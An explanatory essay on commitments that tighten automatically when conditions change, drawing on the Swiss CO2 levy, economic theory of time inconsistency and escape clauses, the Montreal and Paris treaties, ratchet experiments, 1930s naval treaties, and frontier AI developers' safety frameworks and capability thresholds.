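# Safety commitments that tighten automatically when market or capability conditions change

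## What a self-tightening commitment is and what problem it addresses

A self-tightening commitment is a promise whose requirements become stricter when a condition stated in advance is met. The condition may be a missed target, a rival's move or a measurement that crosses a threshold. Treaties, loan agreements, environmental regulations and budget laws contain such promises. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have also published them. If a model proves able to do certain dangerous things, the company must strengthen its safeguards and, in some cases, halt its plans.

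Switzerland's carbon levy on heating fuels is a simple first example. Article 94 of the *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012) lists the levy's increases. One raises it to 120 francs per tonne of CO2 from 1 January 2022 if emissions from thermal fuels in 2020 exceed 67 per cent of their 1990 level.

That step has six parts. The baseline obligation is what producers and importers of coal, heating oil and gas already owed, which was 96 francs a tonne. The trigger is the condition that activates the clause, together with the measure used to tell whether it holds, in this case 2020 emissions as a share of 1990 emissions. The third part is the body that does the measuring, here the Federal Office for the Environment. The response is what the clause requires once the trigger is met, a levy of 120 francs. The time allowed was about six months, since the office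 published its 2020 figures in July 2021 and the new rate applied from January. The last part is the power of override, the ability to cancel, delay or rewrite the clause before or after its trigger is met. It is easy to overlook because it often lies outside the clause. The Swiss government had written this step by ordinance and could have amended it the same way, but it was bound by the legislature, whose law capped the levy at 120 francs, as Argus Media's *Switzerland closes CO2 law revision gap* noted.

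*Swiss CO2 taxes to rise in 2022* (Le News, 2021) reports that emissions in 2020 were 31 per cent below the 1990 level, short of the 33 per cent the clause required. This shortfall triggered an increase of a quarter in the levy. Only weeks earlier, in June 2021, Swiss voters had rejected a new CO2 law in a referendum, according to the energy research firm Enerdata. The clause meant that opponents needed a new political decision to stop the increase, whereas supporters would otherwise have needed one to raise the levy just after losing a vote. Much of the appeal of self-tightening commitments comes from this change in who has to act.

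The drafting also mattered. The government inserted the 2022 step on 25 November 2020, five weeks before the end of the year it measured, so the exact figure can hardly have changed how anyone heated a house that year, though fuel users could have guessed that another step was coming because the levy had been rising on missed targets since 2008. An earlier step had set a higher levy for a larger miss. From 2016 the levy would be 72 francs if 2014 emissions exceeded 76 per cent of the 1990 level, and 84 francs if they exceeded 78 per cent.

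### Four kinds of clause

Clauses that can tighten an obligation come in several designs, and four names cover most of them.

| Clause | What it does | Example | How automatic | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratchet | Lets an obligation move only towards greater strictness | The Swiss levy steps, all of which go up | Varies from case to case | Tightens only |
| Escalator | Changes an obligation by a set rule when an outside condition changes | A rent that follows a price index | Fully: a formula gives the result | Tightens or loosens |
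| Reopener | Obliges the parties to renegotiate, without fixing the result | A wage deal that sends employer and union back to the table if inflation passes 5 per cent | Only the talks are automatic | Tightens, loosens or changes nothing |
| Snapback | Restores earlier restrictions unless the parties agree to keep them lifted | The UN sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal | Automatic unless the parties agree to stop it | Tightens, up to the earlier level |

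The terms overlap slightly. "Ratchet" describes the direction of change and the other three describe the mechanism, so the Swiss levy is a ratchet that runs by formula. A ratchet need not be automatic. For example, a treaty may forbid governments to weaken their targets but let each government set its own next target.

How automatic the response is determines who has to act. Under a reopener, the party that wants stricter rules must still win the negotiation, and a party that opposes them can simply refuse to concede. Under a snapback, the restrictions return if nobody acts. The direction of adjustment matters most when the trigger turns out to have been a false alarm. Under an escalator, the rule loosens again once the condition passes, while a ratchet keeps the stricter rule in place until somebody overrides it, which gives people a respectable reason to do so. A one-way clause may also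 tempt people to hide good performance if it will later be used to set a harder target, which economists call the ratchet effect.

### Promises that are cheap to make and costly to keep

The classic argument for binding a future decision, even though the person who makes it will know more, comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977). The paper describes a flood plain where, on balance, society would prefer that nobody build. If people knew that the government would never pay for dams and levees, they would stay away. But they know that once houses are standing, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. Each decision is reasonable when it is made, but together they lead to the outcome society wanted to avoid. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan made today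 stops being the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

A two-period model makes the point exact. A policymaker chooses a policy π₁ and later a policy π₂. Private people choose x₁ and later x₂, and everyone agrees on a measure of social welfare, S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂). People look ahead, so their first choice depends on the policy they expect in the second period as well as on the current one. Write X₁ and X₂ for the rules by which their choices respond. A policymaker who waits until the second period treats x₁ as settled and picks the π₂ for which

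∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A policymaker who could fix π₂ from the start would add one more term to the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁].

This term is the effect of expected later policy on early choices, multiplied by what those early choices are worth. In the flood plain example, it represents the houses that people would not have built. The two policies coincide only if the term is zero, which happens when early choices either do not respond to expected policy or do not affect welfare. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker weighs the entire future, so they point out that shortsightedness is not to blame. The problem arises because nothing makes the later policymaker count the influence that the later decision had, through expectations, on choices already made.

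Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, it is most efficient to let everyone copy it, but if governments always allowed this, there would soon be few new inventions. Governments therefore set patent terms in advance and keep to them.

This argument for rules also allows rules that respond to conditions. In a footnote, the two economists note that their framework can handle uncertainty if each decision becomes a function of something observable. A trigger is such a function: 96 francs if emissions fall far enough, 120 if they don't. The harder problem is that writing a rule down does not remove the later temptation to break it. A government can announce that it will never build levees and then build them. Promising to tighten requires almost no sacrifice at signing. The sacrifice comes when the trigger is met, which is also when the person who made the promise, or a successor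 who never liked it, has the most to gain from overriding it.

### Gaps, renegotiation and escape

Even a sincere promise leaves gaps. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Moore and Hart (1988) start from the observation that people drafting a contract usually cannot specify every contingency that will matter. They ask how far the parties can fill the gaps by including a mechanism that revises the terms later. A self-tightening clause is such a mechanism. One discouraging result is that only a limited range of revisions will survive, because the parties can always agree to replace the old contract.

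Threats are the commitments most vulnerable to renegotiation. Suppose a contract provides that a client will cancel a building project if the foundations are not ready by March, and that cancellation would cost client and builder five million each. If the foundations are late, both sides do better by amending the contract than by carrying out the threat, so they amend it. The builder could foresee this in January and so had less reason to hurry. A threat is therefore weak, however firmly worded, if carrying it out would hurt everyone who can change it. It is stronger if someone who benefits from it must consent to any change. When a promise has no counterparty, as with a policy that a company publishes on its own website, the company can change it without negotiating with anyone.

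The best clause may be one that allows some escape. Almost all trade agreements include an escape clause, which lets a country suspend a concession without breaking the treaty or leaving it. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, set out to explain why governments would want one. In their model, two identical countries bargain over a penalty for using the clause, then play a repeated trade game in which each is tempted to protect its own firms while the other keeps its market open. In every period a random shock, such as a price collapse or a shift in domestic alliances, changes how hard those firms press for protection, and neither government can predict future shocks. Without an escape clause, a government under severe pressure has to cheat, and the punishment may end the agreement. The clause lets that government raise its barriers, openly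 pay the penalty and resume cooperating in the next period with its reputation intact.

How well an escape clause works then depends on the size of the penalty for using it. If the penalty is too small, governments use the clause constantly and the treaty secures little cooperation, but if it is too large, a bad enough shock makes them leave the treaty altogether. The two countries in the model settle on a moderate penalty. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the post-war treaty on tariffs, a country that invoked the escape clause had to negotiate compensation with the exporters it hurt or face equivalent retaliation. Complaints about "dumping", which allege unfairly low prices, offered the same protection with a smaller penalty. Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make treaties easier to conclude, since a government that can suspend its obligations for a while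 has less reason to fight over every term at the start.

The two lines of theory are more compatible than they seem. Kydland and Prescott object to discretion that can be used without penalty, while Rosendorff and Milner defend discretion that carries one. Rosendorff and Milner add that some institution has to verify that the country that escaped actually bore the penalty, a condition that matters a great deal for promises outside trade. Without that check, other governments could not tell a temporary escape from a quiet abandonment. An override therefore need not ruin a self-tightening commitment, but it probably does if the promisor can use it without penalty or in secret.

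### Why the question arises for AI

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many have a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such rules "if-then commitments" and gives an example: if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will add security measures, deployment controls and real-time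 monitoring. In the terms used above, a capability threshold is a trigger and the safeguards are the response.

Developers made these promises while competing with one another, and a developer that stops to meet one may lose ground to a rival that does not. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that companies often rely on private internal tests, so outsiders struggle to check whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that one company's weaker trigger puts pressure on the others to match it. Some promises explicitly apply only if rivals take comparable precautions. Outsiders have also had little say over changes. When Anthropic revised its framework in May 2025, in ways that some observers read as a weakening, no external body could demand a justification or impose consequences, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*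 (2026). California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but developers still set their own thresholds. The matter became more pressing on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, unless it has bound itself beforehand.

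### Three tests

Whether a self-tightening commitment has worked depends on whether the trigger fired when it should have, whether the response followed, and who could have stopped it.

The first question needs care when a trigger has never fired, because the danger may not have arisen, the measurer may have missed it, or the drafters may have set the threshold where nothing would ever reach it. On the second question, a response can follow on paper but fall short of what the clause required, or come too late to matter. The third question applies even to clauses that held, because a clause has not yet been tested if nobody with the power to override it had a reason to do so.

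The Swiss levy passes the first two tests, and the government allowed the increase, which it could have stopped. In a comparable case in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first model the company had placed at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold called for stronger safeguards during development and before release, and OpenAI delayed parts of both stages for several weeks while it built and tested the safeguards. So the trigger fired and OpenAI responded, even though the delay put it at some disadvantage. The two cases differ on the third test. In Switzerland, an environment office took the measurement and fuel importers paid the levy,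 whereas OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the company's own board oversees the decision.

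## The Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement: treaties designed to be strengthened

Some treaties begin with limits that their own negotiators consider too weak and include a procedure for tightening them later. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams. The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to hold global warming well below 2°C. In both cases, a modest start helped persuade countries to join, and negotiators relied on later rounds to strengthen the commitments. Governments later tightened the ozone limits until they had banned almost all CFC production, but their climate pledges still fall far short of the Paris goal.

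### How governments tightened the ozone limits

The original 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of those levels from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. The last cut would take effect by default unless two-thirds of the parties present and voting, together accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore keep the cut in force on their own.

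The halving never became the effective limit, because governments replaced it with stricter limits. They used a procedure in Articles 2(9) and 6 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). At least every four years, the parties must assess whether the controls are adequate, using reports from panels of scientific, environmental, technical and economic experts. They may then adjust the limits. The secretariat must circulate any proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must first try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority can decide if that fails.

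In 1987 that majority also had to represent at least half of total consumption, which gave large consumers extra weight. The London Amendment of 1990, in the text kept by the UN Environment Programme, replaced this condition with a requirement that most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting agree.

The decision then binds every party, including any that voted against it. Under the wording reproduced in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, it normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary, the UN Secretary-General, notifies the parties. No national parliament has to ratify it. A government that dislikes the new limit must either comply or leave the treaty.

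In 1995, governments used this procedure to slightly tighten the caps on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less than CFCs do and which industry had adopted as interim replacements. Each industrial country's cap had been its own 1989 HCFC consumption plus 3.1 percent of its 1989 CFC consumption. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* cite the expert assessments and lower that percentage to 2.8. Governments adopted the change on 7 December 1995, and it became binding on all of them on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

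This procedure is a reopener. Assessments happen on a schedule, but they do not oblige anyone to tighten anything. The procedure is unusually strong because a decision applies to all parties at the same time. Governments have so far adopted their adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows what would happen if a majority imposed a limit on an unwilling major country.

An adjustment can change the rules only for chemicals the treaty already covers. To add a new chemical, governments need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments used both routes in London in 1990. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), adopted on 29 June, entered into force on 7 March 1991. The amendment from the same meeting, which added further chemicals and set up a fund for developing countries, did not take effect until August 1992. The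 European Community approved it only in December 1991, and the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991) states that the Community could not carry out some of the amendment's provisions unless every member state approved it too.

The London adjustments replaced a plan to halve CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s with a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, about five years after the protocol was signed, governments brought the date forward to 1996, with small exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had until 2010. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the Copenhagen adjustments also bound all parties without ratification.

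In 2007 governments used the same procedure to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs. Industrial countries moved their main deadline from 2030 to 2020, and developing countries moved theirs from 2040 to 2030, with small allowances for servicing old equipment after those dates. Developing countries also agreed to freeze consumption in 2013 instead of 2016. In return, the parties promised them stable and sufficient funding for the extra cost.

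### Why the ozone limits held

Several things that might explain the treaty's success were present at once, and nobody can rerun it with one feature removed to see which mattered. Some chemicals and countries offer partial tests.

The simplest explanation is that CFCs turned out to be replaceable, but in 1987 manufacturers had no commercial substitute for them in refrigerators or car air conditioners, and the prospect of limits gave them a reason to develop one. Methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, is a better test. Industrial countries agreed to phase it out by 2005, but American strawberry and tomato growers argued that the alternatives did not work well enough. The parties granted the United States exemptions that in 2005 amounted to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. So the same treaty and procedure allowed temporary exceptions where substitutes were poor.

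Producers' interests probably also helped. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop producing them. Large chemical companies could hope to sell the replacements at higher prices, and uniform limits prevented competitors from undercutting them with CFCs. The slower phase-out of HCFCs is consistent with this explanation. Companies had only just invested in making HCFCs, and governments allowed decades to phase them out, compared with a few years for CFCs.

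The treaty also bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which gave importing countries a reason to join and exporting countries a reason to stay. Any party can withdraw with a year's notice, though none has. But the ban explains why countries joined and stayed better than it explains why they agreed to tighten the limits, because a country could have remained in the treaty and opposed every new limit.

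Financial help mattered most where compliance was expensive. China and India joined only after the parties agreed in London to create the fund. Russia, whose economy had collapsed, missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties restricted its exports, foreign donors paid to close its plants, and production stopped at the end of 2000. The limit alone did not stop Russian production, and a stricter text would not have done so either.

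On this evidence, the availability of substitutes determined how quickly governments were willing to tighten limits, while funding and trade rules stopped the countries that had the most trouble keeping up from leaving. The adjustment procedure made tightening faster and assured each government that its competitors would face the new limit too, but it did not create the will to tighten.

### Paris leaves the response to each government

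The Paris Agreement has a timetable for becoming stricter, but its parties do not tighten it by collective decision. Each government writes its own pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution, and must submit a new one every five years. Article 4.3 provides that each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the previous one. Treaty drafters normally use "shall" for a firm duty, so lawyers tend to read "will" here as an expectation. A global stocktake, also held every five years and first completed in December 2023, assesses whether the pledges together are enough to meet the agreed goal.

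Governments are supposed to consider the stocktake's findings when they write their next pledges, but the procedure requires nothing more. No formula divides the shortfall among countries, no majority can impose a cut, and the agreement's compliance committee has no power to punish. Governments can even ignore the expectation of progression. Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022) point out in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect* that more than half of the pledges updated by the Glasgow climate summit of 2021 did not meet it. The European Union had earlier offered to raise its planned cut for 2020 from 20 to 30 per cent, depending on other countries' efforts, but the Paris Agreement contains no general rule of that kind.

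The latest round of pledges, which set targets for 2035, was the first to follow a stocktake. Pledges were due on 10 February 2025. In *UNEP* (2025), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, Tandon and Keating report that 95 per cent of countries missed the deadline and only 13 updated their 2030 targets. The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, then asked for pledges by the end of September. At that point the European Union had still not agreed on one, and offered a "statement of intent" to cut emissions by between 66.3 and 72.5 per cent from 1990 levels, according to Carbon Brief's *Half of global emissions covered by 2035 climate pledges*. By 18 November 2026, 21 months after the deadline, 167 parties had submitted pledges, according to a draft decision from that month's climate summit (UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026)).

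The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) estimated that the withdrawal would by itself cancel about 0.1°C of progress. Countries that left Paris faced no trade ban, and the Trump administration did not need any other government's consent.

UNEP's newest assessment, published on 21 October 2026, compares governments' pledges with the cuts needed. Global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent. If governments carried out all their pledges, emissions would fall by 11 to 15 per cent from that level by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Keeping the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as possible would require a 45 per cent fall, and even on that path warming would peak at around 1.7 to 1.8°C. Emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above that path and 6 billion tonnes above a path that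 stays below 2°C.

The 16 billion tonne figure is the smaller of two possible estimates of the gap. Last year, UNEP measured the gap against a path that kept warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, which it now considers impossible. Against that path, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a reprint of UNEP's summary. UNEP had good reason to change the measure, since a target that nobody can reach can't guide policy. But the change meant that years of delay had made the reported gap smaller, which is awkward for a measure meant to prompt stronger action.

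A separate UN count points the same way. Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports that 154 countries' pledges would cut emissions by 6 per cent by 2035, or 9 per cent if they also met their conditional targets. Scientists consider a cut of about 60 per cent from 2019 levels necessary for 1.5°C. A year earlier the UN had estimated a cut of 10 per cent, but it had to model many missing pledges and still counted the United States. (UNEP's percentages are higher partly because it uses a different base year.)

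Expected warming has nonetheless come down since 2015. IISD's *New NDCs Narrow Emissions Gap But Gap Remains Large* (2025) reports a fall from 3–3.5°C to 2.3–2.5°C if governments kept their pledges. How much of this the treaty caused is uncertain, because solar and wind power also spread faster than even optimistic forecasters had expected. The latest round of pledges added little. UNEP's 2026 figure for warming under the pledges is 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives the same figure for the 2030 and 2035 targets, unchanged from a year before, and describes climate action as stalled for five years.

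### Ratchets and reviews in the laboratory

Real treaties have no control group, so economists have tested treaty features in games that students play for money. The results suggest that a rule against lowering one's contribution can lead people to contribute less at the start.

Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, recruited 340 participants at the University of Magdeburg and put them in 85 groups of four. In each of five periods, every participant received 100 units of money and chose how much, g, to contribute to a common fund. With G as the group's total contribution, a participant's payoff for the period was

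4.4(100 − g) − 0.02(100 − g)² + G − 100.

The first two terms are the value of the money a participant keeps, which rises more slowly the more they keep. A selfish participant compares that value with the one unit they gain from each unit contributed. Setting the derivative to zero gives −4.4 + 0.04(100 − g) + 1 = 0, so g = 15. Each unit contributed is worth four to the group, because all four members benefit. Replacing the 1 with a 4 gives g = 90. If everybody contributed 90 instead of 15, each would earn about 60 per cent more.

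Some groups could choose freely in every period. In others, nobody could contribute less than in the previous period, and in a third set, everybody had to contribute more each period until they reached the maximum. Each group played the five-period game five times, starting afresh each time. The table shows cooperation on a scale where 0 is the selfish contribution of 15 and 100 is the ideal contribution of 90.

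| Rule in Gallier and Sturm | Groups | First period | Last period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 30 | 49% | 29% | 40% |
| Contributions may not fall | 28 | 11% | 32% | 22% |
| Contributions must rise | 27 | 10% | 30% | 20% |

Contributions rose over time under both ratchets, while they fell under free choice. But participants under the ratchets started so cautiously that the later increases could not make up for their low initial contributions. Standard theory had predicted no loss from the milder ratchet, since a selfish player would contribute 15 every time.

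The likely reason is fear of being exploited by the other players. Under free choice, participants can contribute generously at first and cut back if the others do not follow, but a ratchet prevents them from cutting back. Participants who had given more than the rest of their group in one game reduced their contributions in the next by about 7 to 9 percentage points under the ratchets, but hardly at all under free choice. The ratchet effect among firms has a different cause, which is fear of being set a harder target.

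How much a ratchet reduces contributions depends on the game. Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, ran a simpler version with 368 participants. First-round contributions were again much lower with the ratchet, at 21 units out of 100 compared with 46 without it, but the later rise almost compensated, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. Splitting each round into five smaller decisions nearly doubled contributions, with or without a ratchet, because participants could risk a little, see what the others did and then risk more. Gallier and Sturm also cite two older experiments in which ratchets helped. In both, people could revise their pledges continuously before anything became final.

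These experiments probably exaggerate how tightly the Paris Agreement binds governments. Participants could not take back a contribution, but a government can submit a weaker pledge, miss its target or leave the agreement. This makes an ambitious first pledge less risky for a government, but also less credible to others. Countries also differ enormously in size and wealth, while the participants were identical.

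Paris also relies on peer pressure. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested it on 195 students in groups of five. Each student held 5 cheap chips worth €0.10 each and 15 expensive ones worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a "catastrophe" was certain to cost each member €20. Each chip above 50 lowered the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points. Above that threshold, contributing an expensive chip was worth €2.25 to the group but only €0.45 to the student who contributed it.

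Each group first set a target, then its members announced individual pledges and contributed in two stages. Neither targets nor pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, the students also graded one another on the German school scale from 1 to 6, before contributing, halfway through or at the end. In every version, the average target exceeded the average pledge, which exceeded the average contribution.

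Grading raised targets and pledges more reliably than it raised contributions. The best result came when students knew that the grades would follow their final contributions. Contributions were then 19 per cent higher than without grading, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, and the average probability of catastrophe fell from 84 to 62 per cent. Students who pledged little gave little, but so did some who pledged a lot. A process that mainly reviews pledges may therefore improve the pledges without changing much else.

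Alt and colleagues tried to fix the ratchet by having each member of a four-person group propose a minimum contribution before the first period. The lowest proposal became the group's minimum, so that nobody would have to start high alone. After that, contributions could not fall. The experiment used data from 464 participants, including 228 from the earlier Gallier and Sturm sessions, and compared a binding minimum with one that members could ignore.

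The binding minimum raised average cooperation to 49 per cent, from 25 per cent under a ratchet alone, and most of the improvement was present from the first period. It works somewhat like a Montreal adjustment, because all participants move together and each knows that the others must follow. But cooperation never rose above 65 per cent of the way to the ideal, because the least willing member set the minimum.

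The voluntary minimum had no significant effect overall. In the first of the five games, cooperation was 49 per cent with the minimum, against 35 per cent with the ratchet alone. But participants then saw others contribute less than the agreed minimum and began to do the same. By the last game, the average contribution was below the minimum that the groups had just set.

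## Clauses triggered by what rivals do: the naval treaties of the 1930s and the EU's conditional climate pledge

The students in these games cut their contributions when others fell short, although no rule required it. A government can write that reaction into a promise by accepting a limit only if its rivals do too, or by reserving the right to exceed the limit if one of them does. The main naval powers put such clauses into two treaties in the 1930s, and in 2007 the European Union offered to deepen its planned emissions cut if other rich countries made comparable ones.

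### How "I will if you will" can work

Suppose two rivals, A and B, must each choose between being careful and going fast. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one unit more by going fast than by being careful, and the same is true for B. Both therefore go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. An unconditional promise by A to be careful doesn't help, because B would still go fast and get 4.

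A conditional promise changes B's choice. If A commits to copying whatever B does, and can see B's move before acting, B can no longer get 4. B gets 3 for being careful and 1 for going fast, so B is careful. This works only if A cannot back out, because once B has been careful, A could get 4 by going fast.

A must also be able to see what B is doing. Say that A detects a fast B with probability p and wrongly accuses a careful B with probability q. Going fast then earns B an average of 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Being careful earns 3(1 − q), because a careful B that A wrongly accuses gets nothing. Care is the better choice for B only if

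p − q > 1/3.

If A caught six cheats in ten but also accused three honest rivals in ten, the promise would just fail. Vague wording causes a similar problem. If A promises to match "comparable" care and nobody has defined the word, B can present almost any conduct as good enough, and A can reject almost any as inadequate.

All this assumes that both sides prefer mutual care to mutual racing. In the 1930s, Japan did not see naval limits that way.

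### Article 21 and the old destroyers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships at 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines for those three countries. France and Italy, which were rivals in the Mediterranean, stayed outside the new limits. Britain had to worry about their fleets as well as Japan's, so it wanted a way to be released from the limits.

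Article 21, in NavWeaps' text of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, let a party exceed its limits if new construction by an outside country materially affected its national security "in the opinion of that Party". The party had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, but nobody checked its claim. The other two could then make proportionate increases.

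Britain did not use the clause for six years. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, attributes this to fear of upsetting the balance among the three ocean powers. In July 1936 Britain announced that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit of 150,000 tons. Countries not bound by the limits had laid down or planned more than 70 submarines in Europe, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936). The United States said it would keep the same amount. Japan kept 15,598 tons of old submarines, according to the American ambassador in London in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*.

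In December Britain used the clause again, to keep five old cruisers. This time it consulted the other two governments first, and the navy minister, Sir Samuel Hoare, thanked them for their helpful attitude (Hansard 1936). Japan kept one old cruiser in return. This did little damage because the ships were due for scrapping and the limits expired at the end of that month anyway. But, as the New Zealand editorial complained, a problem in the Mediterranean had led to larger fleets in the Pacific.

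### One refusal and the 16-inch gun

Japan walked out of the talks on a successor treaty when the others refused it naval parity. Italy would not sign while it was under League of Nations sanctions for invading Ethiopia. In March 1936 Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty, which limited the size and guns of each ship but no longer limited the size of fleets.

Diplomats called two different provisions of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps) an "escalator clause". Article 4 lowered the maximum battleship gun from 16 inches to 14, but the maximum would return to 16 if any of the five Washington powers failed to agree to the lower limit by 1 April 1937. This was an escalator in the strict sense, because the date and the number were both fixed. Under Article 25, if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the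 limits, each party could depart from them as far as it thought necessary, after giving notice and consulting the others for three months. The treaty set no new maximum tonnage, although many later books say it did, as the historian Matthew Wright points out at Navy General Board.

By January 1937 Britain, the United States, France, Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and several smaller naval powers had agreed to the 14-inch limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships, according to a telegram from the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*). Britain planned to ask Japan whether it wanted to be the only country opposed. Japan replied that it would not accept limits on the type of ship without limits on numbers, and on 27 March it formally declined, as the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told Parliament (Hansard (1937)). Under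 Article 4, that refusal alone was enough to restore the 16-inch maximum.

In June the American government tried to preserve the 14-inch gun limit by asking Britain, France, Italy and Japan whether they would keep to it anyway (the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* gives the text). The appeal failed, and the US Navy put 16-inch guns on its two new battleships.

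Britain could not make the same switch. It had to order the guns for its 1937 ships by late 1936, months before Japan's deadline, so all five battleships of the *King George V* class carried 14-inch guns. The Admiralty had hoped to arm the later three with 16-inch guns. Britain had pushed hardest for the smaller gun, and it was the only major naval power to arm a new class of battleship with it. A clause that depends on a rival's answer can put the most cooperative party at a disadvantage if that party has to make its own decisions first. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accounts for such lead times by recommending four months' notice for leaving an AI treaty, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

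### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

The size limit lasted a little longer. In March 1937 a Washington newspaper reported rumours of one or two Japanese ships of 45,000 tons with 18-inch guns (U.S. Naval Institute, *United States*, 1937). Early in 1938 the three treaty powers asked Japan whether it was building such ships, and Japan refused to give any information.

The evidence that Japan was building oversized ships was thin. The French told their partners that they could not establish it, and warned of grave consequences for France if anyone departed from the treaty. Johnson reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that the Japanese ambassador in London had asked, on his own initiative, what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. The Foreign Office wanted a statement that Japan was building nothing beyond the limits, figures for its largest ships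 and guns, and warning of any change. Japan did not give these assurances.

On 8 March, in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), Hull admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship, and he therefore considered Article 25 a weak legal basis. Later that month, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed arguing instead that, because Japan would not answer, the treaty powers had no alternative but to accept the reports. This in effect made the trigger Japan's refusal to deny that it had an oversized ship, rather than the ship itself.

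The suspicion was correct, though the evidence for it was poor. Japan had laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937, a ship with 18-inch guns and a displacement of more than 60,000 tons, far beyond what the rumours suggested. If Japan had been bluffing, the treaty powers would have released themselves from the limit by the same reasoning.

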